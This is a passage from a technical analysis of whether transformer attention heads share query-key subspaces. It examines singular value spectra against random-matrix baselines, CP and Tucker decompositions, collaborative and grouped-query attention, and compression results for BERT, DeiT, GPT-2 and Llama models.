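The comparison depends on how far BERT's curve lies above the 87% reference point. "Almost all" presumably means more than 87%, but the paper's text doesn't give a figure. Suppose for illustration that it means 95%. Random heads would need about 355 directions to reach that level, and BERT would need 256. That difference would be real, but much smaller than the one between 256 and 768.

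The comparison with chance also depends on whether the singular values are squared. If the curves used plain singular values, the random baseline at one third would be about 69%, and "almost all" would be much further from chance. The labels make this unlikely, but anyone repeating the measurement would need to compute both curves in the same way, because the 87% can't be assumed to hold for a different measure.

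Dewage and colleagues provide better numbers for the two factors of the product, but not for the product itself. They compared the attention weights of 11 pretrained models with random-matrix predictions. In BERT-base, averaged over the layers, 275 of the 768 directions held 86.5% of the energy of the concatenated query matrix, and 276 held 86.7% for the concatenated key matrix. By the Marchenko–Pastur formulas above, the same number of directions in a random matrix would hold about 77%. The attention output matrix, which mixes the heads' results, was closer to random, with 261 directions holding 79.7% of the energy, compared with about 75% for a random matrix.

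Dewage and colleagues kept the 275 singular values above an edge of the random part of the spectrum, which they estimated from the median. For a square matrix, the usual edge formula then puts the cut-off at twice the median squared singular value. About 241 directions of a purely random 768 × 768 matrix would also pass this cut-off, so 275 should not be read as the number of directions that BERT has learned. The extra energy in the 275 directions is more informative than their number.

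In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found a similar pattern when they compared the weight matrices of BERT, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Averaged over the layers, the query matrices in all three models deviated from the law more than the attention output matrices did, and they had more singular values that were unusually large.

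So BERT's query and key matrices are more concentrated than chance, by about ten percentage points of energy. If their strong directions were unrelated to each other, the product of two such matrices would normally be more concentrated than the product of two random ones. It is therefore likely that the BERT curve does lie above 87%. That still leaves several explanations for the excess:

- Several heads may put much of their energy in the same directions.
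- A few heads may be much larger than the others.
- Individual heads may have more uneven spectra than random heads do.
- A head's query and key matrices may resemble each other.

Only the first of these is sharing between heads.

The last explanation has some support in BERT. *What can a Single Attention Layer Learn?* (2023) plotted corners of the query-key products in four of BERT-base's layers and found that many had their largest entries on the diagonal. Such a head tends to give high scores to tokens whose vectors resemble each other, and its queries and keys must weight the coordinates in similar ways. Independent random matrices lack this structure. In the extreme case, W_K equals W_Q, and the singular values of the product are the squares of those of W_Q. The Marchenko–Pastur law then puts 91% of the energy in the top third of the directions, so the baseline rises by four points even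 though the heads are no more related to each other than before.

There are also hints of real sharing. Dewage and colleagues looked for input coordinates with unusually large total weight in a layer's queries or keys. In BERT-base, coordinate 381 stood out in the queries of seven layers and the keys of eight. But a coordinate's total can be large because many heads use it or because one head uses it very strongly, so this doesn't settle the question either. Even if many heads do use a few prominent coordinates, that is much less sharing than twelve heads reading the same 256 dimensions.

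### Low energy does not mean unimportant

Inferring inefficiency from energy also assumes that directions with little energy contribute little to the attention scores. The energy of a query-key product equals the average squared score it would give to random token vectors whose coordinates are independent, with average 0 and variance 1. But real token vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so a weight direction with a small singular value can still produce large scores if the inputs vary strongly along it.

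Experiments on other models suggest that small singular values matter. In LLaMA-1-7B, Dewage and colleagues set to zero 139,423 randomly chosen singular values below their cut-off, across the query, key, value and output matrices. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but by 6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Staats and colleagues also found that removing small singular values after fine-tuning significantly degraded performance. Neither experiment isolates the query-key product, but both give reason not to dismiss the last few percent of energy. Testing whether BERT can manage with fewer shared query-key dimensions requires replacing the projections and measuring the model's accuracy.

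### Controls that would make the curve informative

The BERT curve alone supports only the claim that the summed query-key products of BERT-base are concentrated in a minority of directions, probably more so than for random heads. Showing that the heads share subspaces would require controls for each of the other explanations.

Dividing each head's product by its norm before adding removes differences in head size, so that every head contributes the same energy. In the example with four large heads, this lowers the share in the top third from 98% to 33%. If BERT's curve hardly changed after this step, large heads could not explain its steepness.

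Newly initialised heads can be a quite informative first baseline if the measure is suitable. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well a linear combination of some heads' projections predicts those of another head. The combination explained less than 5% of the variation in every layer at random initialisation, but a high share in pretrained models. A baseline close to zero leaves much more room to see a learned effect than a baseline of 87%.

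But untrained heads differ from trained ones in many ways besides sharing. A stricter control keeps the trained heads and scrambles only their relation to each other. It draws a random reordering of the 768 input coordinates for each head and applies it to the rows of both the head's query matrix and its key matrix. This preserves the head's singular values and norm, and it keeps any large diagonal entries of the head's query-key product on the diagonal. Because each head gets a different reordering, any directions the heads had in common no longer line up. Summing the scrambled products for each of many draws gives a range of curves for heads that are like BERT's but share directions only by chance. The gap between this range and the real curve would measure how much the heads' alignment contributes.

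Even a clear gap would not solve the problem of heads A and C, because the sum would still merge directions that the heads use differently and cancel those they use with opposite signs. Avoiding this requires stacking the heads' products instead of adding them, so that they stay separate.

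## BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT and DeiT: replacing separate projections with shared ones

If the heads of a layer share query-key dimensions, the layer should still work when rebuilt from a smaller common set. Cordonnier and colleagues tested this by designing an attention layer with shared projections, converting trained models to it, and measuring accuracy as they reduced the number of shared dimensions. Measuring accuracy avoids the need to assume that directions with little energy are unimportant.

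BERT lost little accuracy when it kept half of its query-key dimensions, and the image model DeiT lost one percentage point when it kept a third. These conversions don't show whether the dimensions could be removed because several heads use the same ones or because individual heads have more than they need. Cordonnier and colleagues could distinguish these explanations in the models they trained from scratch, where sharing had a small but consistent advantage.

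### One set of projections for all heads

In collaborative attention, as Cordonnier and colleagues call their design, a layer has a single query matrix S_Q and a single key matrix S_K. Each has 768 rows and n columns, where n is the shared width. Every head uses the same query q = S_Q^T x and the same key k = S_K^T y. What distinguishes head i is its mixing vector m_i, a list of n learned weights, one for each shared dimension:

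score_i(x, y) = m_i[1] q[1] k[1] + … + m_i[n] q[n] k[n] = x^T S_Q diag(m_i) S_K^T y

Here diag(m_i) is the matrix with the mixing vector on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As before, the head divides this score by 8 and applies the softmax.

Standard attention is a special case of collaborative attention. For BERT's layer, S_Q consists of the twelve query matrices side by side and S_K of the twelve key matrices side by side, so n is 768. The first head's mixing vector has ones in the first 64 places and zeros elsewhere, the next head's has ones in the following 64, and so on. Collaborative attention allows any weights, including negative ones, so a head can use more or fewer than 64 dimensions and several heads can share a dimension.

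A BERT-base layer has 1,179,648 query and key weights. With shared projections of width n, it has 1,548 × n, including the mixing vectors, or 396,288 when n is 256. The values and the rest of the model don't change, so at that width BERT shrinks only from 108.3 to 99.0 million parameters. Cordonnier and colleagues acknowledge that pruning whole heads can save more.

Computation can even increase, because each head now multiplies n pairs of numbers per score instead of 64. For 128-token texts, a layer of width 256 needed 70% more arithmetic than the standard layer, but ran slightly faster on the graphics card used (2.11 versus 2.28 milliseconds).

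### How the conversion works

To convert a trained layer, Cordonnier and colleagues stacked the query-key products of its heads into a three-way array T. For BERT it has 12 slices of 768 × 768 numbers. They then approximated T with a CP decomposition (canonical polyadic decomposition), which writes an array as a sum of n simple terms:

T[i, a, b] ≈ M[i, 1] S_Q[a, 1] S_K[b, 1] + … + M[i, n] S_Q[a, n] S_K[b, n]

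For a fixed head i, the decomposition gives W_Q(i) W_K(i)^T ≈ S_Q diag(m_i) S_K^T, where m_i is row i of M. The collaborative layer uses exactly these three matrices, S_Q, S_K and M. Fitting them to all of BERT took a few minutes and used no text. CP is a restricted form of the Tucker decomposition, which *Tucker Attention* (Klein, Kusch and colleagues, 2026) turned into a trainable attention layer.

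The standard layer, written with blocks of ones, is always an exact solution at a width of 768. A smaller width usually gives only an approximation unless the heads share suitable dimensions.

Heads A and C from the four-dimensional example do. Head A computes x₁y₃ + x₂y₄ and head C computes x₁y₄ + x₂y₃, and together they have four query-key dimensions. Two shared ones are enough:

- The first multiplies x₁ + x₂ by y₃ + y₄.
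- The second multiplies x₁ − x₂ by y₃ − y₄.

Head A's score is half the first plus half the second, and head C's is half the first minus half the second, so their mixing vectors are (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2). The CP decomposition keeps both dimensions because it works on the stacked products, whereas the summed product kept only the first.

An exact conversion to width n requires every head's query subspace to lie in the n directions of S_Q and every head's key subspace to lie in the n directions of S_K. It therefore implies sharing on both the query and key sides, which a steep spectrum of the summed product does not.

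The reverse does not hold. For example, another head that computes x₁y₃ − x₂y₄ reads the same two planes as A and C, but the three heads together need three shared dimensions. Two dimensions provide only two basic products to mix, and the three scores are linearly independent.

Suppose all twelve heads in a BERT layer use the same 64-dimensional query subspace and the same 64-dimensional key subspace, but pair the directions in unrelated ways. Within those subspaces, the heads' products have 12 × 64 × 64 = 49,152 entries in total, and each CP term has 12 + 64 + 64 − 2 = 138 adjustable numbers. An exact conversion would then almost always need at least 357 shared dimensions, so a layer that fails at a width of 256 could still have heads with identical subspaces. A layer may also fail because the fitting algorithm doesn't always find the best CP decomposition.

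### What happens to the biases

Of the terms that BERT's biases add to a score, only the one that favors certain keys regardless of the query affects attention. The key bias doesn't appear in it, so the converted layer can drop the key bias. To keep the query bias, Cordonnier and colleagues stored one vector of 768 entries for each head:

v_i = W_K(i) b_Q(i)

The converted layer adds v_i^T y to head i's score. Because v_i comes from the original matrices, the conversion exactly preserves this query-independent part of the score, however small the shared width is. Some heads' attention patterns might depend largely on this term, for example if they mostly attend to one of BERT's special markers. The conversion would change the attention of such heads little, even if it approximated their query-key products poorly.

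### BERT and DistilBERT

Cordonnier and colleagues tested the converted language models on GLUE, a collection of English tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they fine-tuned the original model, converted all its attention layers, and fine-tuned it again. They did the same with DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, and ALBERT, which saves parameters by reusing one layer. The scores are medians of three runs, averaged over the tasks.

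| Model | Shared width | Parameters (millions) | GLUE average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | Original | 108.3 | 83.0 |
| | 768 | 108.5 | 83.2 |
| | 384 | 101.4 | 82.5 |
| | 256 | 99.0 | 81.7 |
| | 128 | 96.6 | 77.6 |
| DistilBERT | Original | 66.4 | 80.0 |
| | 384 | 62.9 | 79.1 |
| ALBERT | Original | 11.7 | 85.3 |
| | 512 | 11.3 | 83.1 |
| | 384 | 11.1 | 77.9 |

BERT thus lost 1.3 points with a third of its query-key dimensions, and DistilBERT lost 0.9 points with half. (The text of the paper gives these two factors the wrong way round.)

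The row for width 768 shows roughly how noisy the scores are. The conversion can be exact at that width, yet BERT's score for judging grammar rose from 54.7 to 56.8 and its score for recognising sentiment fell from 91.7 to 90.1. Shifts of about two points on a single task are therefore uninformative, and the half-point drop in the average at width 384 may be too. The drop at width 128 is clearly real. BERT lost 11 points on judging grammar, the largest drop, and four to five points on the three tasks with the most training data.

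The second round of fine-tuning adjusts the whole model to its new layers. A good score in the table therefore shows that BERT can learn to work with fewer shared dimensions, but not that the trained heads already had them in common.

Cordonnier and colleagues also evaluated BERT without this step on three of the tasks. Its scores held down to a width of about 512, two thirds of the original. Below that, they began to fall, though a second fine-tuning recovered the loss down to 256. The 512 figure is more relevant to what the heads had learned. A reduction to that width is also much less impressive than a reduction to the third of the dimensions that held "almost all the energy" of the summed product.

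### Why ALBERT did worse

ALBERT lost 2.2 points at width 512 and 7.4 at 384, where BERT lost only half a point. Cordonnier and colleagues suspect that using the same layer at every depth forces ALBERT's heads to learn different projections, which leaves less overlap to exploit. This is plausible, since one set of heads has to serve every layer, but they did not measure the overlap between ALBERT's heads, and there are other explanations. For example, errors could build up in ALBERT because it applies the same distorted layer repeatedly, whereas each layer in BERT has its own approximation error.

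Results on individual tasks suggest that the second fine-tuning matters too. At width 384, ALBERT lost at most 1.7 points on the three tasks with the most training data. On the task with the least, judging whether one text implies another, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 49.5%, about chance. Its score for judging grammar, another task with little data, fell from 58.3 to 40.7.

The conversion probably did a lot of damage that the small tasks had too little data to repair. If the narrower layer simply lacked capacity, the large tasks would probably have suffered more too. ALBERT's average at 384 is therefore weak evidence about how many dimensions its heads need. Its heads may still overlap less than BERT's, because more overlap would have meant less damage.

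### DeiT-B, converted without any retraining

The cleanest conversion result comes from DeiT-B, an image classifier that cuts a picture into patches and treats them as tokens. It has the same width and number of layers and heads as BERT-base. Cordonnier and colleagues converted a trained DeiT-B in under ten minutes and, without fine-tuning it, tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs.

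The original model classified 81.7% of the images correctly. The converted model reached 81.8% at width 768, 81.6% at 512, 81.3% at 384 and 80.7% at 256. At width 256, it used a third of the query-key dimensions and had no further training, but its accuracy fell by only one percentage point. The approximation therefore preserved most of what the attention scores contribute to the model's classifications, including differences between heads that the summed product could have hidden.

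### The missing control

None of these conversions shows how much of the saving comes from sharing. One could also shorten each head separately, without looking for common dimensions. In BERT or DeiT-B, keeping only the 32 strongest of the 64 directions in each head's query-key product gives a total width of 384. If the model works just as well after these separate cuts, the conversion shows only that heads have more dimensions than they need.

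The comparison would be fair because separate cuts are a special case of CP. Their mixing vectors contain blocks of ones, as in standard attention, but with 32 ones per head instead of 64. Both methods also need the same storage, apart from the small mixing vectors. The best CP decomposition can't have a larger squared error than the best separate cuts, so the difference in error measures what the layer gains from letting heads share dimensions.

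If the four-dimensional heads A and C may have only two dimensions in total, cutting each head separately leaves it with one of its two equally strong directions and preserves 50% of the energy. Two shared dimensions preserve 100%, a gap of 50 percentage points. If head C is replaced with head D, which reads different directions from head A on both sides, separate cuts still preserve 50%, but no two shared dimensions can do better, so the gap is zero.

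For real layers, the gap would still need a random baseline, because unrelated heads of BERT's size overlap slightly by chance and a flexible decomposition can fit that overlap. Scrambling the input coordinates differently for each head, as proposed for the BERT spectrum, would provide this baseline. The comparison should include the converted models' accuracy as well as the squared error, since a lower error may not mean higher accuracy.

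### Models trained with shared dimensions from the start

Cordonnier and colleagues ran a version of this control when they trained models from scratch. They used the original transformer design, with eight heads and a total query-key width of 512, to translate English into German. They reduced this width in models with ordinary separate heads and in models with shared projections, and measured translation quality in BLEU.

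| Total query-key width | Separate heads | Shared projections | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 27.40 | 27.58 | 0.18 |
| 256 | 27.10 | 27.41 | 0.31 |
| 128 | 26.89 | 27.40 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 26.77 | 27.31 | 0.54 |

With shared projections, the model matched the original at a quarter of the width. Separate heads of the same total width, with 16 dimensions each, scored half a point lower. The advantage of sharing grew as the width shrank, as expected if heads can make good use of common dimensions. In each row of the table, the shared and separate models had almost the same number of parameters, but the shared models took 6–17% longer to train. The table gives one score per setting and no spread between runs, so the smaller differences may be partly chance.

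The separate heads also did well, losing only 0.63 BLEU with an eighth of their dimensions, so most of the original width was unnecessary even without sharing.

A DeiT-B shortened to three layers, also trained from scratch, reached 68.1% on ImageNet with separate heads, both at the full width of 768 and at 384. With shared projections, it reached 68.2% at 384. Halving the width therefore did not reduce accuracy with either method, and sharing made almost no difference. The methods differed clearly only at 192, where shared projections reached 68.0% and separate heads 67.5%.

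Given these results, we can't safely attribute BERT's good score at 384 to sharing. Cutting a trained head does more damage than training a short one, so separate cuts might have hurt BERT more than they hurt this image model, but we can't tell without the control. The from-scratch results also show only that heads can work well with common dimensions when the architecture provides them. They don't show whether heads with separate matrices learn common dimensions anyway, which is the question here.

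In November 2026, SS tested a stricter form of sharing in which each head has only one projection and uses the neighbouring head's projection as its key matrix. This halves the number of query-key parameters. Small models with this design came within half a percentage point of standard ones in classifying news articles and images. They learned more slowly or failed on some tests of recalling paired items. One such model with 16 heads reached 8% accuracy after a long training run, compared with 97% for the standard model.

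### Joint and per-head cuts in large language models

Later, in *Palu*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2024) directly compared joint and per-head cuts, though for keys and values instead of query-key products. They wanted to reduce the memory that a large language model needs for the keys and values of earlier tokens. They halved the stored dimensions in three ways: separately for each head, jointly for groups of four heads, and jointly for all heads in a layer. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better.

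| Model | Original | All heads jointly | Groups of four | Each head separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.62 | 6.01 | 6.75 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.28 | 9.12 | 10.11 | 12.38 |

The joint cut was much better in both models. On six tests of everyday reasoning, Llama-2-7B averaged 65.1% originally, 64.8% after the joint cut and 57.8% after the separate cuts. Chang and colleagues suggest that separate cuts fail to capture information the heads share.

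However, the joint cut also has the advantage of rebuilding each head's keys from all the layer's stored dimensions, while a separate cut uses only that head's own. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 heads per layer, this makes the matrices for rebuilding the keys 32 times as large as in a separate cut. The joint version then has as many key weights as the original model, about twice as many as the separate version.

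Random heads would show a similar gap. Llama-2-7B's key matrix for a whole layer is 4,096 by 4,096. If its entries were independent random numbers, the best half of its directions would hold about 89% of its energy. By the same limiting law, the best half would hold only about 57% for a single random head with 128 columns. Chang and colleagues used real input data to help choose their cuts, so these figures don't translate into perplexities. Still, a joint cut would beat separate cuts of the same width even if the heads shared nothing beyond chance, and this must account for part of the difference in the table. A CP decomposition has much less of this advantage because it uses no more storage than separate cuts.

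In *TensorLLM*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compressed the query, key, value and output matrices of all heads in a layer together. The heads shared a set of basic directions, and each had its own small table of weights for combining them. In the most extreme case, they compressed these matrices by a factor of 247 in one layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the model's accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions rose slightly, from 19.6% to 20.2%.

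This is weaker evidence for shared subspaces than it seems. Gu and colleagues compressed only one layer at a time, and a model can often tolerate heavy damage to a single layer. They also found that the best settings differed between datasets. Their control compressed one type of matrix at a time instead of one head at a time, so it doesn't measure sharing between heads.

Compressing every layer this way is much more harmful. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions*, applied a method modeled on TensorLLM to whole models and cut storage for the attention weights to 60% of the original. Perplexity rose from 4.89 to 5.52 for Llama-2-13B and from 6.85 to 34.10 for Qwen2.5-7B.

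Their own method, which also takes the model's inputs into account, did better. With 20% of the storage, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 7.52, compared with 9.00 when they compressed the query, key and value matrices separately. But each of those matrices contains all the heads of its type, so heads can already share directions when the matrices are compressed separately. The difference in perplexity comes from compressing the three types together and from a more compact format.

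*LatentLLM* (Koike-Akino, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which jointly compressed the stacked query-key products of all heads, has the same limitation. After a 40% reduction in size, the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model had a perplexity of 18.0, compared with 27.2 for the best method that compressed each matrix separately. However, the comparison was with compressing whole matrices, not single heads, and *LatentLLM* also changed other parts of the compression.

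Chen and colleagues rescaled the matrices of all heads to the same size before looking for common directions, so that large heads would not dominate the result. When they left out this step at 20% storage, perplexity rose from 10.4 to 19.8 in Llama-3-8B and from 12.5 to 74.3 in Qwen2.5-7B. This matters for measuring sharing, because it shows that differences in head size can strongly affect which directions a joint method selects, even when the method keeps the heads separate instead of adding them. A CP decomposition of BERT's stacked products has the same weakness unless one first divides each product by its norm.

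## GPT-2: stacking the heads' products instead of adding them

Cordonnier and colleagues stacked the heads' query-key products for their conversion, but they computed BERT's spectrum from the sum of those products, in which directions from different heads can merge or cancel.

Klein and colleagues computed spectra from the stacked products themselves, using versions of GPT-2 that they trained from scratch. GPT-2 is a text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2019. The version they used has the same dimensions as BERT-base, so a layer's stack forms a 12 × 768 × 768 array.

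### Three ways to unfold the stack

Only matrices have singular values, so we must first rearrange the array into a matrix. The three natural ways to do this are called unfoldings. We write P_i for head i's query-key product.

- **Query unfolding:** Place the products side by side, [P_1, …, P_12], to get a 768 × 9,216 matrix. Its columns span every direction that any head reads on the query side, so a low rank means that the heads read from a common query subspace.
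- **Key unfolding:** Do the same with the transposed products. A low rank means that the heads read from a common key subspace.
- **Head unfolding:** Write each product as one row of 589,824 numbers. The rank of the resulting 12-row matrix is the number of products needed to build all twelve as weighted sums.

The four-dimensional heads from earlier show how the unfoldings differ. Head B has the same product as head A, head C reads the same planes as A but pairs their directions differently, and head D reads different directions on both sides.

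| Pair | Rank of query unfolding | Rank of key unfolding | Rank of head unfolding | Rank of summed product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Low rank in the head unfolding is a much stronger condition than shared subspaces. Twelve heads that share one 64-dimensional query subspace and one 64-dimensional key subspace can have twelve linearly independent products, because those subspaces allow up to 64 × 64 = 4,096 of them. A full rank of 12 is therefore no evidence against shared subspaces. A rank of 8 would mean that the other four heads' products are linear combinations of eight heads' products. All twelve query subspaces would then lie in the span of those eight heads' query subspaces, which has at most 8 × 64 = 512 dimensions.

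### Computing the query spectrum

The squared singular values of the query unfolding are the eigenvalues of a 768 × 768 matrix:

P_1 P_1^T + P_2 P_2^T + … + P_12 P_12^T

For a query direction u of length 1, the energy in the stacked matrix is |P_1^T u|² + … + |P_12^T u|². Each term is a square, so the heads can't cancel each other. For example, if one head computes 10x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ and another computes −10x₁y₁ + x₃y₃, the direction they share disappears when their products are added. In the stacked matrix, the three query directions have energies 200, 1 and 1, so the shared direction holds 99% of the total.

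The spectrum also survives any reparametrisation, since it depends only on the products. Writing out one term shows why:

P_i P_i^T = W_Q(i) [W_K(i)^T W_K(i)] W_Q(i)^T

The 64 × 64 matrix in brackets contains the strength of the head's keys in each of its dimensions. If we multiply one head's queries by 10 and divide its keys by 10, this matrix makes the two factors cancel, so the sum doesn't change. Without it, the sum would give the spectrum of the concatenated query matrices, which does change. The formula also takes little compute, because we never have to build the full 768 × 9,216 matrix.

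Gu and colleagues' joint compression stacks the query and key matrices themselves instead of their products, so a rotation inside one head can change the result.

Large heads can still dominate the query spectrum, as they can the summed one, unless we first divide each P_i by its norm.

Random heads need a new baseline. In a random head, the matrix in brackets is close to a multiple of the identity, so the query unfolding behaves almost like a single random square matrix. Its squared singular values follow the free product of two Marchenko–Pastur laws, one for a square matrix and one for a 768 × 64 matrix. (The free product is the rule for multiplying large independent random matrices.) A calculation from this law gives the following shares for GPT-2's dimensions:

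| Directions kept, out of 768 | Query unfolding of random heads | Summed product of random heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 28% | 39% |
| 128 | 49% | 62% |
| 256 | 75% | 87% |

The lower baseline leaves more room to detect sharing. For comparison, the top 256 directions would hold 33% if the heads had perpendicular subspaces and equally strong directions, and 100% if all the heads read the same 64 directions.

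In the head unfolding, random heads give an almost flat spectrum. The cosine similarity between two random products of this size is typically about 1/768, so after normalisation the top eight of the twelve directions hold about 67% of the energy, barely more than the two-thirds they would hold if the spectrum were exactly flat.

### A procedure for measuring sharing

For a layer without rotary encoding, these steps give all three spectra and a baseline:

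1. Compute each head's product P_i and divide it by its norm.
2. Add up P_i P_i^T over all heads for the query side, and P_i^T P_i for the key side.
3. Find the eigenvalues of both sums, and record the share of the total that the largest 64, 128 and 256 hold.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of products. The eigenvalues of this 12 × 12 table are the head spectrum.
5. Reorder the 768 input coordinates at random, differently for each head but identically for its queries and keys. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and do this for 100 random draws.
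6. Report the gap between the trained values and the scrambled ones, layer by layer.

Step 5 uses scrambled heads instead of new random ones because each head's singular values affect the result. If every head had 32 equally strong, randomly oriented directions instead of 64, the layer's top 256 directions would hold about 90% of the energy instead of 74%. The spectrum would look much more concentrated, even though the heads would still overlap only by chance. Scrambling preserves each head's singular values, so the baseline would also rise.

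Using the same reordering for a head's queries and keys matters for the head spectrum because it preserves any resemblance between them. If every head's key matrix equalled its query matrix, the products of heads with unrelated subspaces would still have a cosine similarity of about 1/12. The scrambled heads would have this similarity too, so it couldn't be mistaken for shared subspaces.

### Tucker decomposition

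A Tucker decomposition describes the stack with one set of directions for each unfolding and a small array C, the core, that connects them:

T[i, a, b] ≈ sum over p, q, r of C[p, q, r] U_1[i, p] U_2[a, q] U_3[b, r]

Here U_2 holds r_2 query directions and U_3 holds r_3 key directions, which all heads share. The core consists of r_1 small tables of size r_2 × r_3 that describe how to pair query directions with key directions. U_1 holds each head's weights for mixing these tables. The smallest r_1, r_2 and r_3 that reproduce the stack exactly are the ranks of its head, query and key unfoldings, together called the Tucker ranks.

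CP is a Tucker decomposition whose core is zero except on its diagonal, so each query direction pairs with exactly one key direction. Cordonnier and colleagues introduced their method as a Tucker decomposition and then added this restriction, leaving a single width to adjust. Without the restriction, ranks of 12, 64 and 64 can exactly reproduce the earlier layer of twelve heads with identical subspaces. CP needed at least 357 shared dimensions for the same layer.

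### Designs that force heads to share

Several widely used attention designs limit the Tucker ranks in advance. Their main purpose is to save memory, because a model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and reloads them for every new token.

In multi-query attention, every head has its own queries, but all heads use the same keys and values. Shazeer (2019) introduced it in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, where it cut the decoder's time per generated token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds in a translation model.

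Grouped-query attention, proposed by Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) in *GQA*, is a compromise between multi-head and multi-query attention. It divides the heads into groups, and the heads in each group share one set of keys and values. A single group gives multi-query attention, and one group per head gives ordinary multi-head attention. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) calls grouped-query attention "all but ubiquitous" in modern open-source models.

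Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compresses each token into a short vector and stores only that vector. Each head builds its own keys and values from it. Each head can also build its queries from a second short vector.

Klein and colleagues derived the highest Tucker ranks that each design allows. For GPT-2's dimensions they are:

| Design | Head rank | Query rank | Key rank |
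| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-head | 12 | 768 | 768 |
| Grouped-query, 4 key heads | 12 | 768 | 256 |
| Grouped-query, 2 key heads | 12 | 768 | 128 |
| Multi-query | 12 | 768 | 64 |
| Latent, 128 numbers for queries and for keys | 12 | 128 | 128 |

In a grouped-query model, a steep key spectrum partly reflects the architecture, because heads in the same group share a key matrix. The random heads in the baseline need to share key matrices in the same groups. Otherwise, some of the difference between the model and the baseline would come from the architecture rather than from training.

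These designs also give some evidence that heads can work with shared keys. Shazeer's English–German translation model scored 26.7 BLEU with eight ordinary heads of 128 dimensions and 26.5 with multi-query attention. Eight separate heads of 16 dimensions, which store the same number of key and value entries as the multi-query model, scored 25.8. The comparison isn't quite fair because the small heads also had shorter queries.

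Converting trained models is less informative about whether heads share subspaces. Ainslie and colleagues divided the heads of a trained T5 model into groups and averaged the key matrices in each group entry by entry, then did the same with the value matrices. They trained the converted model for another 5% of the original number of steps. The average score on seven tasks was 47.2 for the original model, 47.1 with eight groups and 46.6 with one. But an average of key matrices depends on the arbitrary coordinates in which each head stores its keys, so the extra training may have had to repair much of the damage from averaging. The model with one group was not useful before that training.

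### GPT-2 with 128 common directions

In Tucker Attention, the model learns the core and the three sets of directions from the start. Klein and colleagues compared it with the other designs by training GPT-2 from scratch on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 600,000 steps. All versions used the same random seed and training settings, including a weight decay of 0.1. The results below are for versions that add position vectors to the input, as BERT does. Lower validation loss is better, and accuracy is the average over eight language tests.

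| Design | Attention parameters (millions) | Validation loss | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-head | 28.3 | 2.861 | 48.2% |
| Grouped-query, 4 key heads | 18.9 | 2.896 | 47.8% |
| Grouped-query, 2 key heads | 16.5 | 2.869 | 47.2% |
| Latent, 128 numbers | 13.0 | 2.937 | 46.3% |
| Tucker, ranks 8, 128, 128 | 7.9 | 2.868 | 47.8% |
| Tucker, ranks 8, 128, 64 | 5.1 | 2.917 | 46.2% |
| Tucker, ranks 8, 64, 64 | 3.2 | 2.950 | 46.5% |

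The parameter counts include the value and output matrices, which Tucker Attention compresses in the same way.

GPT-2 did almost as well when all twelve heads of a layer shared 128 query directions and 128 key directions as it did with separate heads. The 0.007 difference in loss is too small to interpret. The version with four key heads did worse than the one with two, even though four key heads can do anything two can, so differences of about 0.03 may be due to chance. The latent version's result may also be unreliable, because Klein and colleagues saw instabilities when training it.

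Sharing worsened performance more clearly in other settings. With rotary encoding, multi-head GPT-2 reached a loss of 2.831, compared with 2.881 for Tucker Attention with ranks 8, 128 and 128. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters and token vectors of 2,048 numbers, perplexity rose from 12.87 with separate heads to 14.29 with 128 common directions on each side. Those 128 directions are one sixteenth of the number available, compared with one sixth in GPT-2.

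Like the results from the translation models that Cordonnier and colleagues trained, these results don't show that ordinary heads end up in a common subspace. They also don't include a control with separate, shorter heads, which would need about 11 dimensions each to roughly match the total width of 128.

### What the trained spectra show

Evidence about ordinary heads must come from the trained multi-head model. Klein and colleagues stacked its heads' query-key products and plotted the singular values of the resulting tensor's unfoldings, with a band showing the spread across the twelve layers. They report that the values decay at similar rates across the modes and conclude that GPT-2 needs far fewer than 768 directions.

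The published analysis gives no numerical values for the spectra and no random baseline, and it doesn't mention dividing each head's product by its norm. Random heads also produce a decaying curve. By the same law as above, half of the singular values in their query unfolding are below 38% of the largest. GPT-2's curve may well fall faster than this, but the analysis doesn't show how much faster or why.

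The head unfolding could be more informative because its random baseline is flat. Klein and colleagues found that the trained latent-attention model had a head spectrum similar to that of Tucker Attention with a head rank of 8, which by design has at most eight nonzero values. This suggests that the latent model's twelve products are close to mixtures of fewer matrices. But the head spectrum is also the most sensitive to differences in the products' size. If the twelve products are perpendicular, its singular values are their norms, so a few large products are enough to make it decay.

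Models trained with different head ranks avoid this problem. On a small collection of Shakespeare's works, lowering the head rank from 6 to 4 in a GPT-2 with 32 query and 32 key directions raised the loss only from 3.987 to 3.989. In image models, by contrast, Klein and colleagues found it better to cut the query and key ranks than to lower the head rank to 2 or less. Together, the heads seem to need several independent products, but perhaps fewer than one per head.

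### Weight decay lowers the rank of each head separately

Weight decay can make the spectrum fall faster than that of random heads, even if the heads don't share subspaces. It does this by reducing the number of directions that each head uses, as *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) explains.

Weight decay favours a balanced split of the product, such as U Σ^(1/2) and V Σ^(1/2). The squared entries of each of these matrices add up to the sum of the product's singular values, so

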